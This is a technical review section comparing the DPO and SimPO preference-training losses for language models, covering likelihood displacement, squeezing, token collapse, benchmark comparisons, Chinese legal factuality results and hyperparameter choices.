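Suppose each answer's vector were a single number on a scale of agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" gives a direction of −1 − (−2) = 1, so the logit of "Yes" rises by 1, while "No" falls by 1 and "Never" by 2. If a model represents doses on a similar scale, training it to prefer 50 mg to 500 mg may favour smaller doses in general, and the logit of 5 mg could rise the most.

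For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\Big\langle \sum_{k} h^{w}_{k},\; \sum_{k} h^{l}_{k}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_{k} h^{w}_{k}\Big\|^2$$

Here *h<sup>w</sup><sub>k</sub>* and *h<sup>l</sup><sub>k</sub>* are the hidden states from which the model predicts the *k*-th token of the chosen and rejected answers. A higher score means that the two answers are more similar and that the chosen one tends more strongly to become less probable. On two general preference datasets, the score identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement.

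Changing one word in a correct answer isolates the error, but it leaves two very similar answers, which complicates factuality training. Meng and colleagues mention the same difficulty in mathematics, where one token separates "2 + 2 = 4" from "2 + 2 = 5". *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that chosen answers became much less probable on both training and test data, and it also names similarity as an important cause.

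Displacement can also change a model's behavior. Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented the drop. Training a model on factuality data to admit ignorance could in principle backfire in the same way.

Training on datasets that rank several answers to each prompt could also make a mostly accurate answer less probable, because most answers are chosen in some pairs and rejected in others. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a small DPO step changes an answer's log-probability in proportion to its true winning rate minus the rate that the model's rewards imply. An answer that wins 75% of its comparisons therefore becomes less probable if the model's rewards imply 90%.

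### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland described a related problem in 2024, using learning dynamics, the study of how training on one example changes a model's predictions on others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out the formula:

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x')\;\approx\;-\eta\;\mathcal{A}(x')\,\mathcal{K}(x',x)\,\mathcal{G}(x,y)$$

Here *x* is the training prompt, *x*′ is any other prompt and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The term 𝒢 is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, 𝒦 measures how strongly an update for one prompt affects the other, and 𝒜 converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. If 𝒦 is large for prompts about two related drugs, a correction to one answer and any side effects of that correction will spread to the other.

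The squeezing effect comes from the part of the update that lowers a rejected token's logit. That part also raises every other token's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely token's logit rises most. Suppose a model is about to state how often to take a drug, with "twice" at 60%, "once" at 35% and "hourly" at 5%. A step of size 1 against "hourly" lowers it to 1%, lowers "once" to 31% and raises "twice" to 68%. If "once" is correct, the update has made the model's most common mistake more likely, although no training pair favoured that mistake.

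When the chosen and rejected answers have different tokens at the same position, the push towards the chosen token cancels this boost to the others. After the answers diverge, nothing cancels the boost at the later tokens of the rejected answer. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) summarise Ren and Sutherland's finding as probability moving towards tokens the base model already favoured.

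*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and displacement as the same phenomenon, but the two explanations suggest different effects on hallucination. Squeezing should make a model more confident in the claims it already gives the highest probability, which helps if they are true but reinforces errors if they are false. Displacement along the direction between two answers could also produce errors that the model rarely made before. Both predictions are inferences from the mechanisms, since these experiments measure probabilities and do not count false claims.

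The choice of rejected answer also affects squeezing. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that read images, links the effect to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already finds improbable. The loss on such a pair is small, but the rejected answer's part of the gradient can remain disproportionately large. Crude invented errors may therefore make poor training data. Near-copies of the correct answer are also a problem, because they are too similar to it. The safest rejected answers probably contain mistakes that the model might really make and differ clearly from the chosen answers.

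### As the rejected answer disappears

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, studied what happens late in training, when the rejected answer has almost no probability left. They write the DPO loss in terms of the two answers' probabilities, π<sub>w</sub> for the chosen one and π<sub>l</sub> for the rejected one, and compare its sensitivity to each:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}/\partial\pi_l}{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}/\partial\pi_w}=-\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_l}$$

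When the chosen answer is ten times as probable as the rejected one, the loss is ten times as sensitive to the rejected answer's probability, π<sub>l</sub>, as to the chosen answer's, π<sub>w</sub>. As π<sub>l</sub> approaches zero, the sensitivity to π<sub>w</sub> vanishes and, for β below 1, the sensitivity to π<sub>l</sub> grows without limit. Yan and colleagues predict three consequences, the "3D" of their paper's title: a drastic drop in the rejected answer's probability, degradation of training into suppressing that answer, and dispersion of the freed probability over answers outside the dataset.

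The unlimited growth arises partly because the pushes are measured against raw probabilities. The two pushes are equal in size and both shrink when measured against log-probabilities. The paper's appendix likewise shows that the gradients on individual tokens are similar in scale for both answers.

Yan and colleagues provide more direct support with a simulation. They trained a tiny network with four prompts and ten possible answers, two of which never appeared in the preference data. The chosen answers became more likely at first, then less likely as the probability of the rejected answers approached zero, and the two unseen answers became more likely. They trained the network for 500 passes over the data (epochs), whereas DPO typically uses about one. They describe the toy model as an amplified version of what happens in real models.

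Removing the reference model does not solve the problem. For SimPO, the sensitivity to π<sub>w</sub> also vanishes, and the sensitivity to π<sub>l</sub> approaches

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}}{\partial\pi_l}\;\approx\;\frac{\beta C}{|y_l|}\;\pi_l^{\,\beta/|y_l|-1}$$

where *C* does not depend on π<sub>l</sub>. This goes to zero if β is larger than the number of tokens in the rejected answer and to infinity if β is smaller. Since SimPO's β is usually between 2 and 2.5, only answers of one or two tokens escape. The exponent also shows that β/|*y<sub>l</sub>*| does the job that β does in DPO. With β = 2, it is 0.1 for a 20-token answer, the same as DPO's default, but 0.01 for a 200-token answer. SimPO's push therefore fades more slowly on long answers.

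Yan and colleagues also trained two real models on mathematics problems. When both answers in each pair came from Baichuan2-33B, the share of fully correct solutions rose from 32% to 37% for the 13-billion-parameter model and from 44% to 47% for the 33B model itself. When both answers came from outside sources, the smaller model's share fell to 27%, but the larger model's rose to 47%. They attribute the harm from outside answers to probability: a model's own rejected answers start out more probable, so their probability takes longer to fall close to zero. The smaller model's result fits this explanation well, but the larger model's does not show the predicted harm.

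### Collapse onto a single token

A preference loss does not change if both answers' scores shift by the same amount. Li and colleagues found such a shift inside models during training. At each position *t* of an answer, they subtracted the original model's hidden state from the trained model's, and averaged the differences over all *T* positions and then over many answers:

$$\bar b=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(h_t-h_t^{\mathrm{base}}\big)$$

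This average is the common-mode offset. It pointed in nearly the same direction for different prompts and for chosen and rejected answers. In four runs that later failed, it lowered the scores of both answers by 15 to 65 nats (units of natural logarithm) per token, but changed the gap between them by less than 3. The loss therefore does little to limit the offset, which can grow until it makes one token more likely than any other.

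In the main experiment, Llama 2 7B was trained to rank four responses to each of 5,383 driving scenarios. The loss resembled SimPO's but had no target margin and a much smaller β. The trained model identified the best response in 99.5% of unseen cases, but when it generated text, it mostly repeated the fragment "textt". The same loss caused collapse in 14 of 17 base models.

Li and colleagues then showed that the offset caused the failure. Adding it to an untrained model reproduced the collapse, while random shifts of the same size did not. Subtracting half of the offset's effect from the collapsed model cut the share of degenerate outputs from 100% to 0%.

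They also tested standard DPO and SimPO on about 15,700 general chat pairs from UltraFeedback. The normal budget was three passes over the data, and the threefold budget was nine. In the table, "degenerate" means repetitive or nearly empty. The win rate is how often an automatic judge preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

| Loss and starting model | Degenerate, normal budget | Degenerate, threefold | Win rate, normal budget | Win rate, threefold |
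|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DPO, Llama 2 7B (LoRA) | 3% | 1% | 68% | 66% |
| SimPO, Llama 2 7B (LoRA) | 0.7% | 28% | 7% | 6% |
| SimPO, Llama 2 7B (all weights) | 0.7% | 80% | 10% | 7% |
| SimPO, Llama 3.1 8B (all weights) | 30% | 86% | 13% | 3% |
| SimPO, Llama 3 8B after SFT (all weights) | 1.3% | 0% | 63% | 34% |

DPO remained stable at both budgets. SimPO collapsed on both base models when it trained all the weights at three times the normal budget. Even at the normal budget, SimPO's low win rates on base models reflect real damage. The answers became strings of unrelated words, which a simple repetition count does not detect.

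The last row is the most relevant to normal practice because developers usually run SFT first. With the SimPO paper's settings, this model improved at the normal budget. At three times that budget it became worse than its starting point, though it didn't collapse onto a single token. There is no DPO run from the same model, so the table can't be used to judge which loss is safer after SFT. The SimPO result suggests caution about making many passes over a small specialist dataset.

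Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how large a gap between the chosen and rejected answers each loss requires before its gradient is close to zero. For SimPO, the gap is about 2.4 nats per token, at which point the chosen answer's tokens are typically 11 times as probable as the rejected answer's. DPO sums the gap over the whole answer, and the answers averaged 182 tokens, so it requires only about 0.3 nats per token. Adding a reference model to the loss that collapsed did not prevent the collapse, which suggests that DPO's protection comes from the smaller gap it requires. By the same formula, DPO would require about 2.5 nats per token on 20-token answers, so models trained on short factual answers may have much less protection.

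### Training without an anchor

In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trace SimPO back to a form of reinforcement learning. They replace the KL penalty in RLHF with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over different answers:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big]\quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\alpha}\Big)$$

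Here ℋ is the entropy and α sets the size of the bonus. Solving for the reward gives α log π\*(*y*|*x*) plus a term that cancels when two answers are compared, as in the derivation of DPO. The result is SimPO's loss without length normalisation or the target margin. Çağatan and Akgün add both as practical modifications. The loss without them is in effect DPO with a reference model that gives every answer the same probability.

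Unlike an entropy bonus, a KL penalty grows as a model drifts from its starting point and pulls it back. Çağatan and Akgün tested both on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. At a learning rate of 10<sup>−6</sup>, the models trained with an entropy bonus overoptimised, meaning that they raised their reward-model scores without writing better summaries, while training with a KL penalty stayed stable. Lower learning rates stabilised the 1B and 6.9B models, but the 2.8B model never beat its SFT starting point.

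In those experiments the models wrote new answers throughout training, whereas SimPO uses stored pairs of answers. Çağatan and Akgün therefore also trained the 1B model with SimPO. At a learning rate of 10<sup>−6</sup>, which works well for DPO, the model overoptimised at every target margin they tried, and larger margins worsened the overoptimisation. The model did much better at 2 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. They ran each setting only once, on small models and a single task.

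Meng and colleagues' carefully tuned SimPO models, by contrast, stayed fairly close to their starting point and did not collapse. The researchers trained them for a single pass over the data, with learning rates from 3 × 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup>. But they found that raising γ made chosen answers less probable.

These findings are compatible. SimPO worked at a low learning rate for Çağatan and Akgün, and at the normal budget after SFT for Li and colleagues. The learning rate that ruined Pythia 1B worked for Llama 3 8B Instruct in Meng and colleagues' experiments, so a setting that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

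### Why an NLL term should help

An obvious remedy is to reward the chosen answer's probability directly. The NLL (negative log-likelihood) term adds the SFT loss on that answer to the preference loss, with a weight λ:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}}-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

In the dosage example, DPO's loss was 0.58 after both runs. With λ = 1, the total loss falls from 1.61 before training to 0.94 after run A, but rises to 2.19 after run B. Yan and colleagues show that the added term still has an effect when the rejected answer's probability is near zero, because the loss remains sensitive to the chosen answer's probability.

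The evidence that adding a supervised term to preference training helps is mixed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Meng and colleagues' Mistral 7B model scored 28% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 22% after either DPO or SimPO. It scored 42% with ORPO, a preference method that includes a supervised term, and they suggest that this term made the difference. But the model scored only 5% with RRHF, which also has a supervised term, and 39% with KTO, which doesn't.

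In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that removing very similar pairs worked better than adding a supervised term. Li and colleagues added an NLL term to their collapsing loss and got a win rate of 64% on UltraFeedback, close to DPO's. But on the driving data, one token still received 71% of the probability that training had freed, though only 2% of the sampled outputs were degenerate. In such cases, the collapse can move to positions after the end of the chosen answer, where the NLL term has no effect.

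## Direct comparisons of DPO and SimPO

Some of the mechanisms described so far favor DPO and others favor SimPO. Testing which ones matter in practice means training the same model on the same data with each loss. Most such comparisons have measured chat quality or mathematics, and few have tested hallucination in specific domains. In the main one that did, on Chinese legal questions, the model trained with SimPO quoted statutes correctly slightly more often than the one trained with DPO. That is too little evidence to choose a loss for medicine or finance.

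### The first results, on chat

In 2024, Meng and colleagues compared the losses starting from two versions each of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B: a base model after SFT and an instruction-tuned model. They trained the base models on the answers that come with UltraFeedback. For the instruction-tuned models, they sampled five new answers to each prompt from the model itself and used a separate ranking model to pick the best and worst, which makes these pairs close to on-policy.

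SimPO scored higher than DPO on the two main chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, in all four settings. On AlpacaEval 2, its length-corrected win rate was 22.0% on the base Llama model, against 18.2% for DPO, and 44.7% against 40.3% on the instruction-tuned one. Its leads on Mistral were somewhat larger. Arena-Hard consists of 500 technical queries, and GPT-4 Turbo judges each answer against one from an older GPT-4 model. SimPO's lead there ranged from 1.2 points on the instruction-tuned Llama to 7.5 points on the base Llama (23.4% against 15.9%). The two methods scored almost the same on a third benchmark, MT-Bench. It has only 80 questions, and Meng and colleagues think small differences on it may be random.

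One of the paper's examples illustrates how little these win rates can have to do with accuracy. The question was how to tell whether someone is really interested in a conversation or just being polite. The DPO model wrote a long list of bullet points, while the SimPO model grouped similar points into categories, which made its answer easier to read but no more correct. SimPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were also up to 26% longer than DPO's, and in a specialist field, a longer answer has more room for false claims.

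### TruthfulQA and what it leaves out

Meng and colleagues also tested their models on the benchmarks of a public leaderboard for open models. The table gives the percentage scores on two of them, TruthfulQA and the GSM8K mathematics problems. "Before" is the score before preference training.

| Starting model | TruthfulQA, before | DPO | SimPO | GSM8K, before | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
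| Mistral, base after SFT | 40.4 | 53.1 | 50.7 | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 66.8 | 66.7 | 68.4 | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 |
| Llama 3, base after SFT | 45.3 | 53.5 | 59.5 | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3, instruction-tuned | 51.7 | 59.0 | 60.7 | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 |

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. One question is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and the tempting false answer is that you will get arthritis. The leaderboard's version scores a model on how much probability it assigns to a list of true answers compared with a list of false ones, rather than on answers it writes.

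Both losses raised the score by 7 to 14 points on three of the four models and barely changed it on the instruction-tuned Mistral. SimPO scored higher than DPO on three models. Its six-point lead on the base Llama is more convincing than its other two leads, which were under two points and may be noise on a test of this size. DPO scored 2.4 points higher than SimPO on the base Mistral.

This is weak evidence about medical or legal facts. People often repeat popular misconceptions and often correct them, so a model has probably seen both the false claim and the correction in pretraining. Preference training then only has to make the correction more likely relative to the false claim. But a model may have seen a rare drug interaction or the number of an obscure statute once or never, and changing the relative likelihood of answers can't supply a fact the model hasn't learned.

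The scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering medicine, law and many other subjects, fit this reading. Neither loss raised any of the four models' scores by more than 0.1 points or lowered them by more than 1.6. The models became better at rejecting popular misconceptions without showing any more knowledge.

The multiple-choice format also misses the errors that matter most in specialist use. A model can rank a true answer above the listed false ones and still write a false answer that isn't listed, as in the earlier example where probability moved from 500 mg to 5 mg. The format can't detect invented citations either, because the model doesn't write any during the test.

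The TruthfulQA gain is also weak evidence about the loss functions. Meng and colleagues were surprised by it, and suggest that UltraFeedback happens to contain examples that emphasise truthfulness. They also note that the dataset focuses mainly on helpfulness and that SimPO does not explicitly take honesty into account. Such a gain can be narrow. After SimPO, the base Llama scored 14 points higher on TruthfulQA but 15 points lower on GSM8K, so it did better on misconceptions while making many more mistakes in arithmetic and reasoning.

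### When both losses get similar tuning

The DPO models in the SimPO paper may have been weaker than they needed to be, because the lowest β Meng and colleagues tried for DPO was 0.01. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) later used the same chat datasets and got DPO's best results at 0.003 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 on Mistral 7B. Researchers may tune an older method less carefully than the one they propose, but Meng and colleagues took more care than most. They chose a learning rate separately for each loss, and for the base Llama they picked the sampling temperature that suited DPO and used it for every method.

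Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight losses for training models directly on preferences. They first gave every model the same SFT, then tried at least six values of β for each loss and, in most cases, three or four learning rates. Their experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total, far more than most specialist projects could devote to choosing a loss.

The easiest task was summarising Reddit posts with Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-4o preferred the DPO model's summary to the reference summary in 91.2% of 500 cases, and the SimPO model's in 91.6%, a difference of two summaries. The model after SFT alone won only 35.6%. Preference training with either loss therefore greatly improved the win rate on this task, although GPT-4o did not count unfaithful statements.

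In chat with Llama 3.1 8B, where there was more room for differences, DPO's win rate on Arena-Hard was 19.0% and SimPO's was 21.5%, with overlapping confidence intervals. SimPO's lead of 2.5 points was about a third of the 7.5 points that Meng and colleagues had found on the almost identical Llama 3 8B. Tuning SimPO further might have widened the lead, since Gorbatovski and colleagues tried only one learning rate for it on this model. On Mistral 7B, SimPO had the best Arena-Hard score of all eight losses.

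"Blur" therefore fairly describes the gap between DPO and SimPO, but not the gaps between all the losses in the study. Gorbatovski and colleagues found a clearer division between pairwise losses, which depend on the difference between two answers' scores, and pointwise losses, which raise the chosen answer's score and lower the rejected answer's independently. On Mistral 7B, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one on both chat benchmarks. DPO and SimPO are both pairwise and differ in the form of their reward, which mattered much less.

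ORPO, another pairwise loss, is the clearest example of how much tuning can change a ranking. In the SimPO paper, it had a 10.8% win rate on Arena-Hard with the base Llama, well behind DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues moved ORPO's supervised term into a separate SFT stage and added a tunable β. With these changes, its win rate on Llama 3.1 8B was 20.9%, slightly higher than DPO's.

The reference model seemed to help in one condition. DPO did better than SimPO when the SFT data was cut to between 1% and 5% of the full set, or roughly 2,000 to 10,000 examples. Many specialist projects have datasets of about that size. However, the experiment started from a base model with no other instruction training, whereas most specialist projects can start from a model that has already had plenty.

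### A ranking that reverses with model size

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found that SimPO performed worse than DPO, at least for small models. Li trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K problems with DPO and 19 alternatives, using the same code and data. At 1.5 billion parameters, DPO averaged 49.8% accuracy over five runs and SimPO 38.2%. After correction for the 19 comparisons, SimPO was the only alternative that differed significantly from DPO.

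A second set of experiments covered four model sizes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The 1.5B figures differ slightly from those above because they come from separate runs.

| Model size | Before | SFT | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5B | 19.6 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 26.1 |
| 1.5B | 31.2 | 54.4 | 49.1 | 38.7 |
| 3B | 10.7 | 18.4 | 14.4 | 6.9 |
| 7B | 75.8 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 85.8 |

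SimPO was the worst of these methods on the three smaller models and the best on the largest, the 7B model. Li trained the 7B model with LoRA and the others with full fine-tuning, but this difference is unlikely to explain the reversal, because SimPO scored 6.9% on the 3B model with both training methods. Li attributes the reversal to scale.

SimPO's poor results on the smaller models may owe a lot to its settings. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 and describes the settings for the 20 losses as published defaults, but Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5. With Li's values, the reward gap reaches the target margin only when

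$$\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}=\frac{\gamma}{\beta}=5$$

which means that the chosen answer's tokens are typically about 150 (e⁵) times as probable as the rejected answer's. In Meng and colleagues' four settings, the corresponding figure was between 1.1 and 2.2. Li's target is so distant that a pair's weight hardly changes during training. It is 0.62 when the two answers have equal rewards, and still 0.56 when the chosen answer's tokens are 11 times as probable. SimPO then comes close to the unweighted method that left Rafailov and colleagues' summariser repeating "when". The comparison at 1.5B is good evidence that SimPO can do badly with unsuitable settings, but not that it does badly when tuned.

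The 7B result needs just as much caution. SimPO beat DPO by only 26 problems out of 1,319. Li also found a software bug that gave every run the same data order regardless of its random seed, so repeated runs were usually exact copies. After fixing the bug, Li reran the 1.5B and 3B experiments and got the same ranking, but did not rerun the 7B experiments. The 7B lead therefore comes from effectively one run of each loss.

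Formatting also accounts for some of the differences. The main score counts an answer as correct only if it appears in a prescribed format. Before training, the 3B model scored 10.7% under this rule but 62.9% under a more lenient one, so the 3B row of the table mostly measures formatting. For the 7B model, the lenient rule would lower SimPO's score to about 81% and raise SFT's to about 80%, nearly closing the nine-point gap between them. Similarly, in a test of legal citations, a model that learns to write "Article 12 of the Inheritance Law" in the expected form may score higher even if it cites the correct article no more often.

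DPO and SimPO performed almost equally outside GSM8K. On MATH, which has harder problems, the 1.5B model scored 26.5% after DPO and 26.7% after SimPO. On three tests of general reasoning, it averaged 59.2% after DPO and 59.0% after SimPO, compared with 59.3% before training. A domain study should therefore train and test models on the facts of interest, because a ranking from another task may not hold for them.

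### Obeying instructions

*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) does report a large difference between the losses. A system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, which come before the user's first message. The paper scores models on five tests of how well they follow these instructions after SFT and then either DPO or SimPO. Across Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B, DPO scored higher in 13 of the 15 comparisons and tied in one. The widest gaps were on a test with distractors, where DPO scored 66.7%, 52.2% and 74.0% on the three models, and SimPO scored 28.4%, 29.6% and 34.3%.

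Gaps of almost 40 points are hard to reconcile with the near-ties that Gorbatovski and colleagues found. The task may favour DPO, or SimPO may have needed different settings, as it probably did in Li's experiments. The result still matters for specialist models, because developers often rely on a system prompt to control errors. A legal assistant told to quote only the supplied statutes will be less faithful if SimPO has made it worse at following such instructions. Comparisons of the losses for such a system should use its real system prompt.

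### Inside the trained models

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, looked for differences in the models' internal states. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, SmolLM3 3B and Qwen3 4B on UltraFeedback with six methods, including DPO and SimPO. At each layer, they then fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to distinguish the chosen answer from the rejected one using only the model's hidden states. If the probe succeeds, those states contain the distinction in an easily readable form.

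The probes did worse on Llama and Qwen after DPO than on the original models, but did about as well after SimPO. The researchers also used crosscoders, which learn a set of features common to the model before and after training and show how each has changed. In the DPO models, features shared with the original model had changed direction.

DPO changed the model's internal states more than SimPO did, even though its loss includes a reference model. This is possible because the loss compares only the probabilities of answers with those of the reference, and two models can give similar probabilities while representing the text quite differently. Some hallucination detectors use a model's hidden states, so a detector fitted before DPO might need refitting afterwards, though Sinha and colleagues did not test this.

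Despite the internal differences, neither method consistently produced better answers. On MT-Bench, which scores answers from 1 to 10, SimPO scored higher on Llama (6.62 against 6.45), while DPO scored higher on Qwen (7.39 against 7.33) and SmolLM3 (4.70 against 4.59). These gaps are small for a benchmark with so few questions. The probes separate answers a judge preferred from those it did not, so they cannot show whether either loss makes true statements easier to tell from false ones.

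### Statutes in Chinese legal answers

Hu, Gan and colleagues (2025) provide the most relevant comparison in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering*, because they trained models with both DPO and SimPO and measured factual errors in a specialist field. They started from Qwen2 7B and GLM4 9B and built about 16,000 legal questions and answers for SFT. GPT-4 Turbo wrote or revised the answers, given the text of real statutes. Three lawyers checked a sample of 100 and judged fewer than 4% low quality.

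The test set has 1,988 questions taken from enquiries to a law firm and from criminal judgments. The strictest of the three measures is the share of quoted statutes whose name, number and text all match a real provision. A language model scores the other two, relevance and truthfulness, from 0 to 10. Relevance measures whether a quoted statute contains knowledge that bears on the question, and truthfulness measures whether the legal advice agrees with the reference statutes.

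| Starting model and training | Correct statutes | Relevance | Truthfulness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2 7B, before training | 7.5% | 5.63 | 8.57 |
| Qwen2 7B, SFT | 24.2% | 5.18 | 8.59 |
| Qwen2 7B, SFT and DPO | 24.7% | 5.76 | 8.83 |
| Qwen2 7B, SFT and SimPO | 28.5% | 5.53 | 8.72 |
| GLM4 9B, before training | 6.5% | 5.12 | 8.52 |
| GLM4 9B, SFT | 26.9% | 5.83 | 8.77 |
| GLM4 9B, SFT and DPO | 28.7% | 6.90 | 9.04 |
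| GLM4 9B, SFT and SimPO | 31.4% | 6.98 | 9.07 |

SimPO beat DPO on correct statutes by 3.8 points with Qwen2 and 2.7 with GLM4. On the other two measures, DPO was better with Qwen2 and SimPO was very slightly better with GLM4. The statute measure deserves the most weight because it matched the majority view of three lawyers in 98 of 100 sampled cases. For truthfulness, the rank correlation between the automatic scores and the lawyers' scores was only 0.62.

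SimPO's lead is still uncertain because Hu and colleagues give one score for each combination, without a margin of error. In Li's experiments at 1.5B, scores for both losses varied between runs with a standard deviation of about two points. If the legal models vary as much, a difference of three or four points between two single runs could easily be chance. Chance is somewhat less likely because SimPO led on both models, but two is a very small sample.

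A model can also raise its score on the statute measure by quoting fewer statutes, because the measure is a share of the statutes it quotes. Where Hu and colleagues used a language model to extract the statutes, they told it to skip any that an answer names without quoting, so the measure could miss a non-existent article cited only by number.

DPO and SimPO both helped much less than SFT, which raised the share of correct statutes by 17 points on Qwen2 and 20 on GLM4. After SFT, DPO added 0.5 and 1.8 points, while SimPO added 4.3 and 4.5. More than two thirds of the statutes that the best SimPO model quoted were still wrong in some respect, so a lawyer would have to check every one.

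The choice of training pairs seems to have mattered more than the choice between the two losses. Hu and colleagues also developed their own method, HIPO, which trains the model in three rounds with a loss that combines DPO and an NLL term. Before each round, the model writes new rejected answers, and the researchers drop the questions it now answers well. On GLM4, HIPO reached 38.4% correct statutes. With DPO alone as the loss, it reached 32.9%, which is 4.2 points more than ordinary DPO and 1.5 more than SimPO. With the combined loss but no selection of hard questions, it reached 28.5%. Hu and colleagues did not try SimPO within HIPO, so SimPO might have benefited just as much from the procedure.

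There is far more work on preference training in medicine than in law, but it includes little direct comparison of DPO and SimPO. *CheXalign* (Hein, Chen and colleagues, 2024), for example, compared DPO with four other losses for writing chest X-ray reports, but not with SimPO. To choose between the two methods, a developer of a medical model has to extrapolate from results in chat, mathematics and Chinese law, or run the comparison.

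### How to compare the losses fairly

A fair comparison trains the same SFT model with each loss on the same preference pairs. The losses need separate tuning because β plays a different role in each, and a value that works well for one can work very badly for the other. Researchers should give each loss a similar number of trials, because the best of 48 runs will usually look better than the best of 12 even if the extra runs differ only by luck. The search ranges in the SimPO paper allowed up to 48 combinations for SimPO and 12 for DPO. Luck from the extra trials is unlikely to explain leads of four to six points, but it could explain a lead of one.

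Settings should be chosen on one set of questions and final scores measured on another. In a specialist field, the two sets should also cover different facts. If a question about a drug's dose appears in training and a reworded version appears in the test, a good score may only mean that the model memorised the answer. The number of training steps should be chosen in the same way as other settings, because the two losses have different scales and their gradients shrink at different rates. Stopping both methods after the same number of steps, or at the same loss, can therefore favour one of them.

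Repeated runs are just as important. With a standard deviation of two points between runs, researchers would need about seven or eight runs of each loss to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points. That is feasible for a 7B model with a few thousand pairs, particularly with LoRA. They should also check that the runs differ, since Li's first runs did not.

A direct comparison of DPO and SimPO has to count errors in answers that the models write themselves. Win rates and multiple-choice scores cannot replace this count, and neither can reward accuracy, which each loss defines differently. The count should include correct claims as well as false ones, because SimPO normalises for length and DPO does not, so the models may well differ in how much they write. Experts should check a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote each one.

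## Hyperparameters that decide the outcome

Hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training such as the learning rate or β, can matter more than the choice between DPO and SimPO. In *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026), changing β alone lowered DPO's win rate in chat from 19.2% to 6.6%, a wider gap than careful comparisons have found between DPO and SimPO on the same benchmark. Most published values come from work on chat quality, and the few hallucination studies that varied a setting tend to favour different values.

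### Values tuned for chat

The hyperparameter search by Meng and colleagues is the usual starting point. They first tried batch sizes of 32, 64 and 128 pairs and between one and three epochs. A batch of 128 and a single epoch generally worked best for every method, so they kept those fixed. For each loss they then tried learning rates of 3 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, 6 × 10<sup>−7</sup> and 10<sup>−6</sup>. For DPO they tried β values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. For SimPO they tried β values of 2.0 and 2.5, with six values of γ from 0.3 to 1.6. The table gives the SimPO settings they chose.

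| Starting model | β | γ | γ/β | Learning rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral 7B, base after SFT | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 3 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| Llama 3 8B, base after SFT | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 6 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 10<sup>−6</sup> |

All of these settings were tuned for chat quality, not factuality. The settings in the last row did well in chat but lowered the model's score on school mathematics problems by 18 points, so settings that work well for chat can be poor for accuracy.

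### Learning rate

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. The model hardly changes if the rate is too low, but too high a rate can damage abilities that the preference pairs don't cover. Meng and colleagues found that the best rate differed between methods and that the choice of rate had a large effect on benchmark scores. SimPO's failure on the small Pythia model at 10<sup>−6</sup> suggests that it probably needs more careful tuning.

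Hallucination projects have used much higher learning rates. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes DPO on a 0.5B model with 21,000 pairs, one epoch, β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup>. In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) used a rate of 10<sup>−4</sup> with LoRA to make summaries more faithful. Small models and LoRA usually tolerate higher rates, so neither value is a safe default for training all the weights of an 8B model.

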